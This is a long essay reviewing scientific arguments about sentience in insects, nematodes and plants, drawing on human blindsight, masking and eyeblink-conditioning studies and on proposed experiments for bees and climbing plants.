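Finding a complete neural mechanism for a trade-off cannot by itself defeat the inference that an animal feels pain, because any creature that feels pain presumably has such a mechanism too. Suppose a person carries a scalding pan across the kitchen because dropping it would hurt a child. Even if neuroscientists could trace every signal from the fingers to the muscles of the hand, and found only neurons exciting and inhibiting one another, nobody would conclude that the pan hadn't hurt.

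What a known mechanism does is replace the behaviour as evidence. Let *S* be the claim that an animal is sentient, *F* its trade-off and *M* the full mechanism that produces *F*. Anyone who knows *M* can already predict *F*, so observing *F* tells them nothing more:

P(*S* | *M* and *F*) = P(*S* | *M*)

The probability of sentience then depends on how likely an animal with that mechanism is to feel anything. For the person with the pan, that probability is very high, because people's reports connect brain activity of that kind with pain. We have no such connection for the worm, and a circuit of three neurons seems like it could easily work without feeling. The worm's trade-off therefore loses most of its value as evidence, though the worm has other neurons and could be sentient for reasons unrelated to crossing barriers.

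In humans too, knowing the mechanism behind a response can undermine a particular inference about pain. The brain sends signals down the spinal cord that turn responses to harm up or down. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* (Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka, 2022) describes some studies in which people's reflexes changed while the pain they reported stayed the same, and others that found the reverse. This mechanism helps explain why the strength of a withdrawal reflex is an unreliable guide to human pain, but it gives no reason to doubt that humans feel pain.

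Brembs is right that a list of behaviours taken as evidence of sentience cannot stay fixed while biologists find out what produces them. A trade-off deserves less weight if it turns out to depend on one synapse, and may deserve more if it depends on memory, attention and several senses. Researchers have not yet traced the mechanism in insects as they have in the worm. There is evidence that centralised reward states in an insect's brain can reduce its response to harm, a more elaborate process than one sensory neuron suppressing another. If the same thing happens when a bumblebee settles on a hot feeder, discovering this would strengthen the case for sentience in bees.

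## Integrated behaviour and the signalling behind it

When a bumblebee settles on a hot feeder rather than a cooler one, her whole body acts together. People who look for a subject behind behaviour give weight to this unity, partly because our own experience is unified. A single listener at a concert hears the music, sees the stage and feels the hard seat all at once. Another reason is that a body can move in only one direction at a time, so something must determine the direction, and people may infer that whatever determines it is also what feels.

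But unity of movement can arise without a single subject. A school of fish turns as one body although each fish only follows its neighbours, and hardly anyone thinks the school has experiences of its own. It matters how an organism produces the unity, and researchers use the word "integration" for at least three different things:

- **Combining signals.** Several inputs jointly determine one response, as when a leaf's guard cells respond to both light and drought.
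- **Feedback between processing centres.** Different parts of a system send signals back and forth, so that each keeps altering what the other is doing.
- **A single model of the body in its surroundings.** The organism represents where it is, what is around it and what it needs in one common form, and uses this to choose what to do.

Combining signals is a weak sign of experience, since the nematode worm can do it with three neurons. It is also what proponents of plant neurobiology usually mean by integration, according to Mallatt and colleagues. Feedback is a stricter test. Most researchers who study animal consciousness think consciousness depends on extensive two-way signalling between neurons, which they can easily record in conscious humans and in other mammals doing the same tasks. But feedback alone cannot be enough, because a thermostat and a boiler also form a feedback loop. The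 best-known argument from integration in insects relies on a single model of the body.

### The insect's point of view

The argument starts from a theory about humans. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker located the basis of consciousness in the midbrain, an ancient region beneath the cortex, and gave a special role to the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that combines the senses and turns the body towards objects. As Birch explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2022), the case for insects combines this theory with an analogy. Barron and Klein, in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), reasoned as follows:

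1. In vertebrates, midbrain structures build a simulation of the moving animal in space, and this is sufficient for subjective experience.
2. Structures in the insect brain, notably one called the central complex, do the same job.
3. So insects have the capacity for subjective experience.

In their later paper, *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) explain why an insect would need such a model. When an insect turns, the whole image on its eyes moves, just as it would if the world had turned. The insect's brain cancels this effect with a copy of the command that produced the turn. The central complex also keeps track of the insect's heading, even if the landmark that fixed it disappears for a while. The mushroom bodies, centres of learning and memory, add what the insect has learned about the value of things, and its bodily state changes that value. The smell of food, for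 example, may attract a fly only when it is hungry. They argue that the result is a representation of the world "from here", in which objects are good or bad for this particular insect.

This is a better reason than unity of movement to connect integration with a subject, because having a perspective is part of what we mean by being a subject. But it doesn't explain why the processing should feel like anything. Klein and Barron openly assume that activity in certain kinds of structure is sufficient for consciousness. They compare themselves to Thomas Hunt Morgan, who used the positions of genes on chromosomes to explain why some are inherited together, before anyone knew how chromosomes carry heredity. However, we can't test their assumption by counting experiences, as Morgan tested his predictions by counting offspring.

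Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) make the main reply, which concerns the theory's account of humans. In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, they argue that the midbrain is neither necessary nor sufficient for conscious experience. Removing the superior colliculus from rodents and primates has only modest effects on their visual consciousness, whereas damage to the primary visual cortex makes people blind. Merker had also cited children born without most of the cerebral cortex, who still respond to some stimuli. Key and colleagues answer that these children often have some cortex, and that many such responses are reflexes, which also occur in children who lack both cortex and midbrain.

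Klein and Barron's version can accommodate the evidence about blindness. It holds that the cortex feeds information into the older structures, so people with a damaged visual cortex could lose their sight because that information no longer arrives. The modest effect of removing the colliculus is harder to explain, though the later theory relies on a wider set of structures. The objection about the children is stronger. They cannot report what they feel, so using them to show that the midbrain is sufficient means inferring their experience from behaviour, and the dispute is about whether that inference is sound.

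Key and colleagues propose that a brain feels a stimulus only if it can predict and monitor its own processing of that stimulus, through several layers of internal models. On their reading of its wiring, the fruit fly's brain lacks the connections to do this for harmful stimuli, so the fly cannot feel pain. They concede that their model may be deficient and their knowledge of insect brains incomplete. Each side therefore relies on a disputed theory of human consciousness. Mallatt and Feinberg, in a 2016 commentary, mostly supported the conclusion about insects drawn from Merker's theory but thought parts of the theory needed modifying. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, accept that there is still no formal certainty about insect consciousness.

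If Klein and Barron are right, most borderline candidates for sentience are excluded. They say that competing motives in the nematode mostly run in parallel and inhibit one another without entering a common framework. They think it unlikely that slime moulds, pea plants or room-cleaning robots have the right kind of processing. These exclusions are provisional, because the exact computation that matters is, in their words, "as yet unknown".

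### Electrical signals in plants

Proponents of plant sentience agree that behaviour needs an integrating mechanism behind it, and they think plants have one. A plant has to coordinate its roots and shoots while dealing with light, temperature, water, nutrients, touch and airborne chemicals. In their 2021 review, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo set out evidence that electrical signals help plants do this.

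Some plant cells produce action potentials, the brief all-or-nothing voltage pulses that also carry signals along nerves. These pulses travel long distances through the phloem, the tissue that transports sugars. Cross-links join neighbouring strands of phloem into a network, which the proponents think could do more than relay signals. Plants also contain glutamate, GABA, dopamine, serotonin and other substances that animals use as neurotransmitters. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo treat it as a working hypothesis that electrical signalling is partly why plants can respond as coherent wholes.

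The best example of a whole-plant response is the reaction to injury. When something damages one leaf of *Arabidopsis*, electrical and calcium signals spread to undamaged leaves, which then make jasmonic acid, a hormone that switches on their defences. The spread depends on proteins related to the glutamate receptors in animal brains.

Some proponents also appeal to integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the information a system holds as a whole beyond what its parts hold separately, measured as Φ. Under the theory, a system is conscious if its Φ is above zero and it is not part of a larger system with a higher Φ. Mediano and colleagues suggest looking for such a system in the plant's vascular network together with its growing tissues. They recognise that signals would have to loop back through the network, because a system whose signals only flow forwards does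 not qualify. Researchers disagree about how to calculate Φ.

### How plant signals compare with nerves

Mallatt and colleagues compared the speeds of these signals. Plants respond to wounding or burning using variation potentials, which are slower than their action potentials and are the nearest thing plants have to the nerve signals that lead to pain.

| Signal | Speed (metres per second) | Time to travel 10 centimetres |
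|---|---|---|
| Animal action potential | 0.5 to 100 | 0.001 to 0.2 seconds |
| Slow human signal after a wound | 0.5 to 2 | 0.05 to 0.2 seconds |
| Plant action potential | 0.04 to 0.6 | 0.17 to 2.5 seconds |
| Plant variation potential | about 0.001 | about 100 seconds |

The fastest plant action potentials overlap in speed with the slowest ones in animals, so speed alone does not separate the two. More importantly, a nerve can signal how strong a stimulus is by firing more often, whereas a plant can produce a new variation potential only every ten minutes to several hours. Each variation potential lasts for more than five minutes, varies greatly in size and fades as it travels. These potentials can therefore signal that something has happened, but they are poorly suited to carrying much detail.

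Plant action potentials also seem to serve a different function from those in animals. They begin when calcium enters the cell, after which chloride and potassium flow out. Water tends to follow these salts, so the pulse changes the pressure inside the cell. An animal's action potential has no such net effect. Mallatt and colleagues argue that plant action potentials probably originated in the regulation of water and salts. They add that action potentials also occur in many tissues without neurons, including some in animals, where they play no part in processing information. Action potentials in plants are therefore weak evidence of anything like a nervous system.

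According to *Cell consciousness* (2024), a critique of the claim that every cell is conscious, the neurotransmitters glutamate and GABA are older than nervous systems. Animals evidently put existing chemicals to a new use, so finding them in a plant does not show that the plant uses them as a brain does.

The phloem network is also sparse. An average neuron in the human brain contacts about 10,000 others, whereas phloem strands run mostly in parallel, with cross-links no more elaborate than those between blood vessels. Robinson and colleagues consider blood vessels a better comparison than nerves. Young stem sections and germinating seedlings have no cross-links at all, yet growing tips and seedlings, including the peas in the Y-shaped maze, do many of the things that proponents of plant consciousness cite as signs of it. Any consciousness behind these behaviours therefore cannot depend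 on the cross-links.

Mallatt and colleagues' most important claim, made in 2020, was that researchers had documented signals travelling forwards through plants but had never detected the electrical feedback that accompanies consciousness in mammals. Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020) said more cautiously in *Anesthetics and plants* that plant signalling was all one-way "as far as we know", citing a personal communication from the plant physiologist Rainer Hedrich. Mallatt and colleagues also stress that scientists understand electrical signalling far less well in plants than in animals, so the failure to find feedback is weaker evidence than it would be in a mouse. The missing evidence of feedback is still a serious gap in the proponents' case, because the integrated information theory they use requires feedback loops.

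Plants do have feedback of other kinds. In peas, beans and their relatives, shoots and roots exchange signals that control how many nodules the roots form to house nitrogen-fixing bacteria. Most of the steps involve small proteins that move through the vascular system, and only the first, local steps are electrical. Defenders of plant integration can fairly cite this loop. But bodies regulate themselves through hormones in much the same way, and nobody thinks the loop that controls a person's blood sugar is conscious.

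Research since 2020 has mostly clarified how the wound signal travels outwards. *Touch, light, wounding* (Pavlovič, 2024) reviews evidence that glutamate released at the wound probably spreads with the flow of fluid through the vessels and opens calcium channels on the way, though rising pressure may instead cause cells to release it locally. Gao and colleagues found that damaged tissue also releases an enzyme, which moves through the vessels and produces a compound that triggers electrical changes in distant leaves. The Italian botanist Ubaldo Ricca had predicted such a chemical messenger long before. Nobody yet knows how the two systems interact, but both work poorly in plants that lack two of the glutamate-receptor-like proteins.

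These findings suggest that the wound response is less like a nerve impulse than like a substance spreading through a circulatory system, with electrical changes where it arrives. They support Robinson and colleagues' comparison with blood vessels, but they do not show the two-way electrical signalling that Mallatt and colleagues found missing.

### A command centre in the root

Some proponents look for a more central organ. Charles Darwin noted that the tip of a root controls the direction of its growth, and František Baluška and his colleagues have called the tip a "brain-like command center". They focus on the transition zone, a small region between the cells dividing at the very tip and those elongating behind them. According to Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, the root's electrical fields are strongest in this zone, and its signals oscillate in synchrony there. Baluška and Yokawa (2021), in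 *Anaesthetics and plants*, add that the zone's cells need a lot of oxygen and recycle small membrane packets at their junctions, similar to what neurons do at synapses. They deny having claimed that plants have true neurons.

The zone may well combine signals that determine how the root bends. But as the tip grows, it leaves the zone's cells behind, and they become part of the elongating root. In maize, all the zone's cells leave it about every 4.7 hours, a figure that Mallatt and colleagues attribute to the plant scientist Wendy Silk. They conclude that the zone cannot form the stable networks that consciousness would need. They also note that its cells are immature, like the cells of an embryonic brain before they have grown their connections.

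Turnover alone would not rule out every kind of processing, because the transition zone keeps its place and its rhythms while cells pass through it. But turnover does make storage difficult. A brain keeps much of what it learns in connections between cells that last for years, while any memory in the transition zone would have to pass from departing cells to their replacements several times a day. Baluška's group would need to show that this happens. Other proponents don't claim that there is a command centre.

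### Plants under ether

The most striking evidence for a likeness between plants and animals comes from anaesthetics. In the nineteenth century Darwin found that chloroform and ether affect the movements of carnivorous plants, and Claude Bernard immobilised mimosa leaves with ether. The plants recovered within minutes once the vapour was removed. More recent experiments showed that ether blocks action potentials in the Venus flytrap, so an insect can walk across the open trap unharmed. Baluška and Yokawa note that anaesthesia makes humans lose awareness, and suggest that the same "could also be hypothesised to occur for plants".

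Later experiments show that a flytrap under ether can still detect touch but fails to transmit the signal. Scherzer and colleagues genetically modified flytraps to make calcium signals visible. When they bent a trigger hair under ether, calcium still rose in the cells at its base, but the signal did not spread into the trap. Ether has a similar effect on wounded *Arabidopsis*. The damaged leaf still produces jasmonic acid, though its response falls to about a quarter of the normal level, and the signal no longer reaches the other leaves.

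Ether's effect on the plant resembles general anaesthesia in humans. General anaesthetics disrupt coordination between brain areas without silencing all neurons. In both cases, local activity continues while communication over longer distances breaks down. In the plant, however, ether disrupts an alarm signal that spreads outwards, while anaesthetics in humans disrupt an exchange between many brain regions. The experiments show that ether stops the plant from acting as a whole, but they don't show that the plant was aware before it was given ether.

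Anaesthetics also affect more than awareness. They change how ion channels and other proteins work in organisms from bacteria to mammals, probably disturb cell membranes, and inhibit the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. Draguhn and colleagues therefore separate general effects on living cells from specific effects on brains, and argue that the general effects are enough to explain what happens to plants. Anaesthetics also differ in their effects on plants. Ketamine, which anaesthetises people partly by blocking certain glutamate receptors, doesn't stop the flytrap from closing or the wound signal from spreading in *Arabidopsis*. A likely reason is that the plant versions of these receptors lack two of the amino acids that ketamine binds to.

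Ether would probably stop the trap from closing whether or not the flytrap felt anything, because it would block the signal that closes the trap. The result is therefore about equally likely whether or not flytraps feel, and should hardly change anyone's estimate that they do. Humans are different because patients can report before and after an operation what they were aware of.

Baluška has also suggested that stressed plants might make anaesthetics, such as ethylene, to relieve their own pain. Draguhn and colleagues say this may deserve experiments but note that plants produce ethylene throughout their lives to regulate growth and ageing. Baluška and Yokawa point out that anaesthetics are particularly abundant in ripe fruits, which plants have evolved for animals to eat. That fits badly with the idea that plants make them to relieve their own pain.

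### Slow and decentralised

Proponents generally answer that none of these differences shows that plants are insentient. Calvo, in *What Is It Like to Be a Plant?* (2017), argued that plants "lack none of the functional structures that are supposedly needed" and may have evolved different structures for experiences of their own. In their review, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo say that ruling out plant consciousness because plants have no brain "begs the very question". Søvik and Perry (2016) would exclude plants in this way by definition, because they make a centralised nervous system a requirement for sentience.

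Slowness is a poor objection to plant sentience. A signal that takes a hundred seconds to travel ten centimetres is fast enough for a shoot that takes hours to reach a support, and if the shoot had experiences, they might unfold slowly. The lack of a centre that integrates signals is more of a problem. Some proponents compare plants with social insects and suggest that consciousness arises collectively from exchanges among many tissues. Mallatt and colleagues doubt that collective consciousness exists. The comparison also does little to support the proponents' case, because it is no clearer that an ant colony feels than that a plant does.

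The answer about brains also doesn't apply to critics who ask for a particular kind of processing, whatever the tissue. In their 2023 commentary, Dołęga, Siekierski and Cleeremans ask proponents to find functional analogues of the mechanisms that cause behaviour in sentient creatures, as well as analogues of the behaviour itself. They see no clear evidence that plants integrate their own states and movements, the state of their surroundings and memory. A plant could meet this demand without neurons, so the demand leaves open whether very different hardware could realise the same state, as Rouleau and Levin think possible.

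Barron and Klein's argument for insect sentience is the kind that Dołęga and colleagues ask for. Barron and Klein identify a job that the vertebrate midbrain does and a differently built structure that does it in insects. The corresponding argument for plants relies mostly on matching components, such as action potentials and glutamate, without showing that they do the same job in plants as in animals. Finding more matches of that kind would not meet Dołęga and colleagues' standard.

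An experiment on climbing plants might show whether a plant takes its own movement into account, as a fly does when it turns. The tip of a climbing shoot sweeps round in slow circles, so the light falling on it changes with its own movement as well as with changes around it. An experimenter could record those changes in light and play them back to a shoot held still. If the free-moving shoot ignored them and the still one responded, that would be evidence of a simple body model, though experimenters would first have to rule out that holding the shoot still had changed its response to light.

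## What humans can do without awareness

Humans can say what they see and feel, so they are the best subjects for testing whether flexible behaviour goes with felt experience. An ability that people have only when aware is better evidence of feeling in a bee than one they keep without awareness, although the bee might manage it in another way.

### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field. In the 1970s Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues asked one such patient, DB, to guess about things in his blind half. He did better than chance while reporting that he saw nothing, an ability that researchers call blindsight. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, blindsight patients can tell an O from an X, and some can shape their hand to grasp an object or walk around obstacles that they deny seeing. The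 walking makes it particularly hard to infer awareness from behaviour, because nobody is prompting the patient to guess. An observer who couldn't talk to the patient would conclude that they saw the obstacles.

*The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) describes the routes that make the condition possible. Some signals from the eyes bypass the primary visual cortex, travelling through the superior colliculus in the midbrain or going straight from a relay station called the lateral geniculate nucleus to other visual areas. Healthy people also use these routes to steer their eyes without being aware of it.

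Blindsight patients respond less flexibly to things they don't consciously see. Patient GY could report the direction of an arrow in his blind field by guessing. When the experimenters asked him to answer with the opposite direction, his performance fell to chance. He could use the information to respond directly, but apparently not to follow a rule that required the opposite response.

Some researchers deny that blindsight is unconscious. They think patients have very faint visual experiences and are reluctant to call them seeing. Signal detection theory shows how that could work. Suppose that a signal in the brain fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of one unit, and that an object raises its average to one. A patient who says "I saw it" only when the signal exceeds three units will report about 2% of the objects. But if the patient has to say which of two places contains the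 object, choosing the place with the stronger signal will be right 76% of the time.

There is evidence for this view. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, replicated the usual blindsight results with patient GR, then gave her a graded scale for reporting her experience. She was accurate only when she reported at least a weak experience. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, found that whether another patient, SL, appeared to have blindsight or degraded conscious sight depended on how they asked her to report what she saw.

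A strict threshold doesn't explain everything, however. Azzopardi and Cowey found that patients were more sensitive when choosing between two alternatives than when saying whether something was there, even after a correction for the difference between the tasks. When experimenters match patients' accuracy in the sighted and blind fields, patients still report awareness only in the sighted field. Derrien and colleagues think that neither view captures the full range of cases. Half the patients in one group could sense, without a visual experience, that something had appeared, yet did no better than chance at detecting or identifying it.

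In a debate between the philosophers Phillips and Block, Phillips argued that it remains an open question whether unconscious perception exists. If it does not, blindsight is no longer a counterexample to the link between behaviour and experience, because even the patient who avoids the furniture dimly sees it. On either view, the failure with the arrow suggests that full awareness helps people use information in new ways, although this evidence comes from a single patient.

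### Masking

Experimenters can produce something similar in healthy people with backward masking, flashing an image and replacing it with another before the viewer notices it. Travers, Frith and Shea showed people arrowheads pointing left or right, followed by a target on one side of the screen. The arrowheads primed a response in the direction they pointed, whether or not a mask hid them. Only people who consciously saw them could also learn where the target tended to appear and change their responses when the experimenters reversed the pattern. The test ran in blocks of 100 trials, so people might still learn such a reversal unconsciously over thousands.

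The evidence is less clear on whether people can combine information from different senses without awareness. When people hear one syllable while watching lips form another, they often mishear the spoken syllable, an illusion called the McGurk effect. Palmer and Ramsey found that the effect vanished when participants did not consciously see the lips. Scott and colleagues then reported that people could learn to associate sounds and images without consciously perceiving either. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch doubts that they excluded everyone who heard something. The sounds were spoken names, and a participant might hear a noise without recognising it as a name.

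In *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), more than thirty researchers with different theoretical views tried to agree on standards for experiments in the field. They made ten recommendations, listed nine unresolved issues, and described the scope of unconscious processing as still hotly debated. Any list of things people can do only when aware is therefore provisional.

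### A tone and a puff of air

The most influential human experiments on learning and awareness use a puff of air to the eye, which makes people blink. If a sound regularly comes before the puff, they begin to blink at the sound. In delay conditioning, the sound is still playing when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, the sound stops about a second before the puff.

Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) played people two sounds, only one of which predicted the puff, and afterwards used a questionnaire to check whether they had noticed the pattern. In the delay version, people learned to blink at the right sound whether or not they had noticed. In the trace version, only those who had noticed the pattern learned to do this. Four people with amnesia learned the delay version but not the trace version. The groups were small, with seven aware and seven unaware people in the trace conditioning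 comparison in Clark's slides, *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*.

Noticing the pattern might have been a by-product of learning, so Clark and Squire then manipulated whether people noticed it. Telling people about the pattern beforehand improved trace conditioning. A distracting task disrupted trace conditioning, even in people who had been told, but left delay conditioning intact.

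A later experiment by Clark, Manns and Squire used the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. After several sounds without a puff, people expected a puff next, and after several with a puff, they expected none. In trace conditioning, they blinked more when they expected a puff. In delay conditioning, they blinked more after a run of puffs, when they least expected another, so their blinking followed the recent pairings rather than their expectations.

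Clark and Squire attributed the difference to the brain systems involved. Delay conditioning can depend entirely on circuits in the cerebellum, but trace conditioning also needs the hippocampus and cortex, which support the kind of memory that people can put into words.

Critics have challenged both parts of this contrast. In *Awareness in Classical Differential Eyeblink Conditioning in Young and Aging Humans* (2001), Knuttinen, Power and colleagues tested two delay and two trace schedules while participants watched a silent film, and found that awareness correlated with learning in both kinds of schedule. Lovibond and Shanks went further, arguing that researchers have not established unaware conditioning of any kind. An early commentary, *Conditioning, awareness, and the hippocampus*, noted that subjective awareness is hard to measure. A questionnaire given afterwards may miss something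 that a person noticed and then forgot.

Clark's group found that learning in a simpler delay task, with one sound, was unrelated to awareness. The correlation was −0.13 for the delay task and +0.49 for the trace task, with twenty people in each. But that sample is too small to rule out a true correlation of about 0.3 in the delay task.

According to *In the Blink of an Eye*, there is much less dispute about trace conditioning. But *Fishnition*, a 2021 critique of using such tests on animals, reports successful trace conditioning with masked sounds and in patients in a vegetative state. If those results are right, awareness makes trace conditioning easier but is not necessary for it.

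These experiments also do not measure what the argument about sentience needs. The unaware participants in Clark and Squire's experiment heard the sounds and felt the puffs, but did not know that one predicted the other. The result therefore connects trace conditioning with noticing a relation, which is different from having experiences. An animal might feel every puff without noticing the pattern. If an animal did learn the pattern, it would have shown something like reportable knowledge in humans, but concluding that it felt the puff would take a further step.

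### Looking for the same contrast in animals

Despite these problems, researchers can use the human experiments to identify abilities that people lose or find harder without awareness, then look for the same abilities, and the same losses, in animals. Birch bases his version of this method on the facilitation hypothesis, the idea that perceiving a stimulus consciously, rather than unconsciously, makes it easier to use a cluster of cognitive abilities on that stimulus. The hypothesis doesn't specify what consciousness is or which part of the brain produces it, so supporters of rival theories can accept it.

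His three candidates for the cluster are trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and learning across the senses. Bees have shown at least part of each:

| Ability | In people | In bees |
|---|---|---|
| Trace conditioning | Awareness of the pattern seems to help, and may be necessary | Honeybees link an odour with sugar that comes about five seconds later, but nobody has shown that they learn how long the gap is |
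| Rapid reversal learning | People did not adjust within 100 trials to cues they could not see | Bees quickly adjust when two colours swap their rewards |
| Learning across the senses | Disputed | Bumblebees trained on a cross-shaped pattern of scent later prefer a cross-shaped image |

Bumblebees may be capable of the missing part of trace conditioning. Boisvert and Sherry gave them one sugar reward and then a second after 6, 12 or 36 seconds. The bees waited longer before sticking out their tongues when the interval was longer, so they can learn roughly how long to wait.

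Birch accepts that a reasonable critic could imagine learning across a time gap, reversal learning and learning across the senses all occurring without experience. He therefore proposes testing whether masking a brief cue prevents all three in bees. If it does, while leaving delay conditioning intact, then one kind of processing seems to support all three abilities, as conscious perception seems to in people. Nobody had run these tests when Birch wrote.

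An alternative explanation is that the mask weakens the signal. A weak signal would impair demanding tasks most in any creature, so bees would still manage delay conditioning but fail the other tasks. To test this, experimenters could weaken the cue in another way, for example by dimming it, until bees did equally well on an easy task with masked and dimmed cues. If masking still disrupted the harder tasks more than dimming did, a weak signal alone would not explain the pattern.

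### Monkeys and the hidden star

In *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) looked for a contrast that a weak signal would not easily produce. They showed 36 people two treasure chests on a screen. A star appeared on one chest, and a reward was always in the other.

When people could see the star, they quickly learned to choose the chest opposite it. When the star lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds before a mask replaced it, they reported not seeing it and did significantly worse than chance, because the unseen star drew them to the wrong chest. Rhesus monkeys also learned the task with visible stars, but with masked ones they chose correctly only 43.5% of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. A second task gave the same result.

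Scores below 50% matter because a cue that was merely harder to use should have lowered performance no further than chance. Ben-Haim and colleagues concluded that monkeys have both nonconscious processing and something like human visual awareness.

The results suggest two processes, but a device without any feeling could have both. One part would turn it towards any flash, however brief, and another would apply a learned rule but need a longer signal. The device would choose the wrong chest after a short flash and the right one after a long one. Ben-Haim and colleagues partly allow for this when they say that monkeys have awareness "or a similarly characterized processing mode".

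The psychologist Robert Hampton, in *Animal consciousness*, called the experiments clever and well conducted, but thought they added another parallel between monkeys and humans without explaining what consciousness contributes. He asked why people should need consciousness to look away from a star when they can learn grammatical patterns and motor skills unconsciously. He denied that the results showed a true double dissociation, which requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two outcomes. The experimenters varied only how long the cue lasted, and measured performance on one task.

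Hampton pointed out that earlier work had found something like blindsight in monkeys too. Monkeys with damage to the visual cortex can locate a stimulus while failing to report that it occurred. But *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* describes a monkey's "report" as an economic decision about how to get a reward, unlike a person's yes or no, which is an introspective report.

### Dissociation as a criterion

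Other researchers want to require contrasts of this kind. The philosopher Patrick Butlin suggested strengthening the criteria for sentience in crabs by asking whether an animal performs differently when it relies on felt and unfelt information. Ivanchei, Coucke and Cleeremans (2023), in *Dissociation between conscious and unconscious processes as a criterion for sentience*, made the same proposal for plants, arguing that researchers must show that a system has both conscious and unconscious processes before ascribing sentience to it.

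Their reasons are partly theoretical, because the main theories of consciousness all define it by contrast with something unconscious. In global workspace theory, separate parts of the brain work unconsciously until a network broadcasts information among them. In higher-order theories, a representation is conscious only if another representation is about it. In recurrent processing theory, processing stays unconscious until signals loop back. Their reasons are also practical, since comparing what people do with and without awareness has been the most productive method in human research.

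This is a sensible standard of evidence, but it would be too strong as a condition for being sentient. A very simple creature might feel everything it processes, so there would be no contrast between conscious and unconscious processing to find. The theories that Ivanchei and colleagues cite may not generalise to such a creature, because they come from research on humans, whose brains do a great deal unconsciously.

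The test is at least easy to describe for bees. An experimenter could flash a colour beside one of two feeders and always put the sugar in the other. Bees that learned to go to the unflashed feeder after a long flash, but went to the flashed one after a brief flash, would show the same pattern as the monkeys. Tests of the other abilities Birch identifies could then help check whether the brief flash affected bees as masking affects people.

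The test is much harder to specify for a plant. Ivanchei and colleagues suggest comparing stimuli that have only local effects with those that lead to a larger coordinated movement. Experiments with ether already show such a contrast, because a flytrap under ether still detects a touch locally but the signal fails to spread. But nothing connects either the local response or the spreading signal with feeling. In humans, reports show which process is conscious, and in monkeys a close resemblance to the human pattern provides some evidence of this.

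A closer analogue would need a learned response that opposes an automatic one. Pea seedlings grow towards light, so an experimenter might try to teach them that a flash on one side predicts lasting light on the other, and then shorten the flash. This test too can't be run until peas are shown to learn reliably by association.

### Feelings are harder to hide than pictures

Nearly all of this research is on perception, mostly vision, so it is about sentience in the broad sense, whereas disputes about crabs and bees are usually about pain. Browning and Birch say that backward masking has no equivalent for affect (states such as pain and pleasure), and they call separating conscious from unconscious affect a largely unsolved problem. A burn can't be masked from awareness as a picture can, because it goes on sending signals after the flame has gone.

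This helps to explain why nobody has shown whether people can make trade-offs between reward and harm without feeling either, a gap that Brown and Birch acknowledge. Ivanchei and colleagues cite one experiment that comes fairly close. Bijleveld, Custers and Aarts found that reward cues people did not consciously perceive increased their effort but did not change how they balanced speed against accuracy. Perhaps awareness matters more for adjusting a strategy than for increasing effort. But the experiment involved no pain, so it did not test a trade-off between reward and harm.

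Researchers could extend this by asking people to hold something painfully hot while masked cues signalled how much money they would earn. If people held on longer for larger unseen rewards, that would show they can weigh a reward against pain without being aware of how much is on offer. But the heat would still hurt, so the experiment could not show whether people can also weigh harm they don't feel. Testing that would require people whose responses vary with the severity of the harm but who sincerely deny that it feels bad. Researchers would also have to check that the denial is accurate, which the dispute over blindsight suggests would be difficult.

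### Whether science can settle the question

The neurobiologist Yoram Gutfreund thinks that the scientific method cannot resolve which organisms are sentient, even with better experiments. In his commentary on plant sentience, he called the findings of cognitive-like behaviour in plants surprising and exciting, but denied that they give a scientific reason to ascribe sentience to plants. He thinks the attempt to do so exposes this weakness in the science of animal consciousness generally. Bennett agreed that the debate is largely empty.

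Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, develops the case with two examples, one of which is the monkey experiment. The experimenters know that humans see the visible star consciously because humans say so, but they set out to learn whether an animal that responds like a human also feels as a human does. He therefore considers the argument circular.

The other example is a study of crows by Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert. The crows had to indicate whether they had seen a flash so faint that they sometimes missed it. After a delay, a colour cue showed them how to respond, so they could not prepare the movement in advance. The activity of certain neurons predicted whether a crow would respond as if it had seen the flash. Nieder and colleagues called this a neural correlate of sensory consciousness. Gutfreund replied that the crows were making decisions, not reporting experiences,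 and that any animal that makes decisions from noisy information must have brain activity corresponding to its choice. By that standard, he argued, all active behaviour would be a sign of consciousness.

Gutfreund is right about the crows, since the study did not compare felt and unfelt decisions. He also draws the stronger, general conclusion that responding without awareness is "equally consistent" with the observations, and that the problem is fundamental rather than a sign of immature science. Like Bennett's claim that cognition can never count towards sentience, this would make the evidence worthless only if the results were exactly as likely without feeling as with it. If an animal does a task in the same way as people and fails under the same conditions, that is some reason to doubt they are equally likely. Gutfreund could answer that the link between awareness and performance in people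 might not hold in other species, so nobody knows how much the finding should count. That is a serious reason for caution, particularly with species unlike us, but it does not prove that the evidence has no weight.

The view has a long history. In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond gave his verdict on sensation as *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know", which *Plant cognition after Darwin* compares with Darwin's own agnosticism. Du Bois-Reymond claimed that nobody could ever explain how matter gives rise to sensation. Finding out which organisms have sensations is a different task, and it may not require that explanation, just as people used the moon to predict the tides long before they could explain the connection.

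Some philosophers, including Tim Bayne and Nicholas Shea, reply by treating consciousness as a natural kind, a category that exists in nature independently of how we classify things. Water is an example. People first identified it by its look and taste, then discovered what it is made of, and could afterwards recognise it as ice or steam. Applied to consciousness, the method would go roughly like this:

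1. Start with people who can report what they experience, and find abilities and brain processes that go with their reports.
2. See whether these come and go together in other circumstances, such as under masking or after brain damage.
3. If they do, look for an underlying mechanism that explains why.
4. Use the mechanism to correct the original tests, and look for it in creatures that cannot report.

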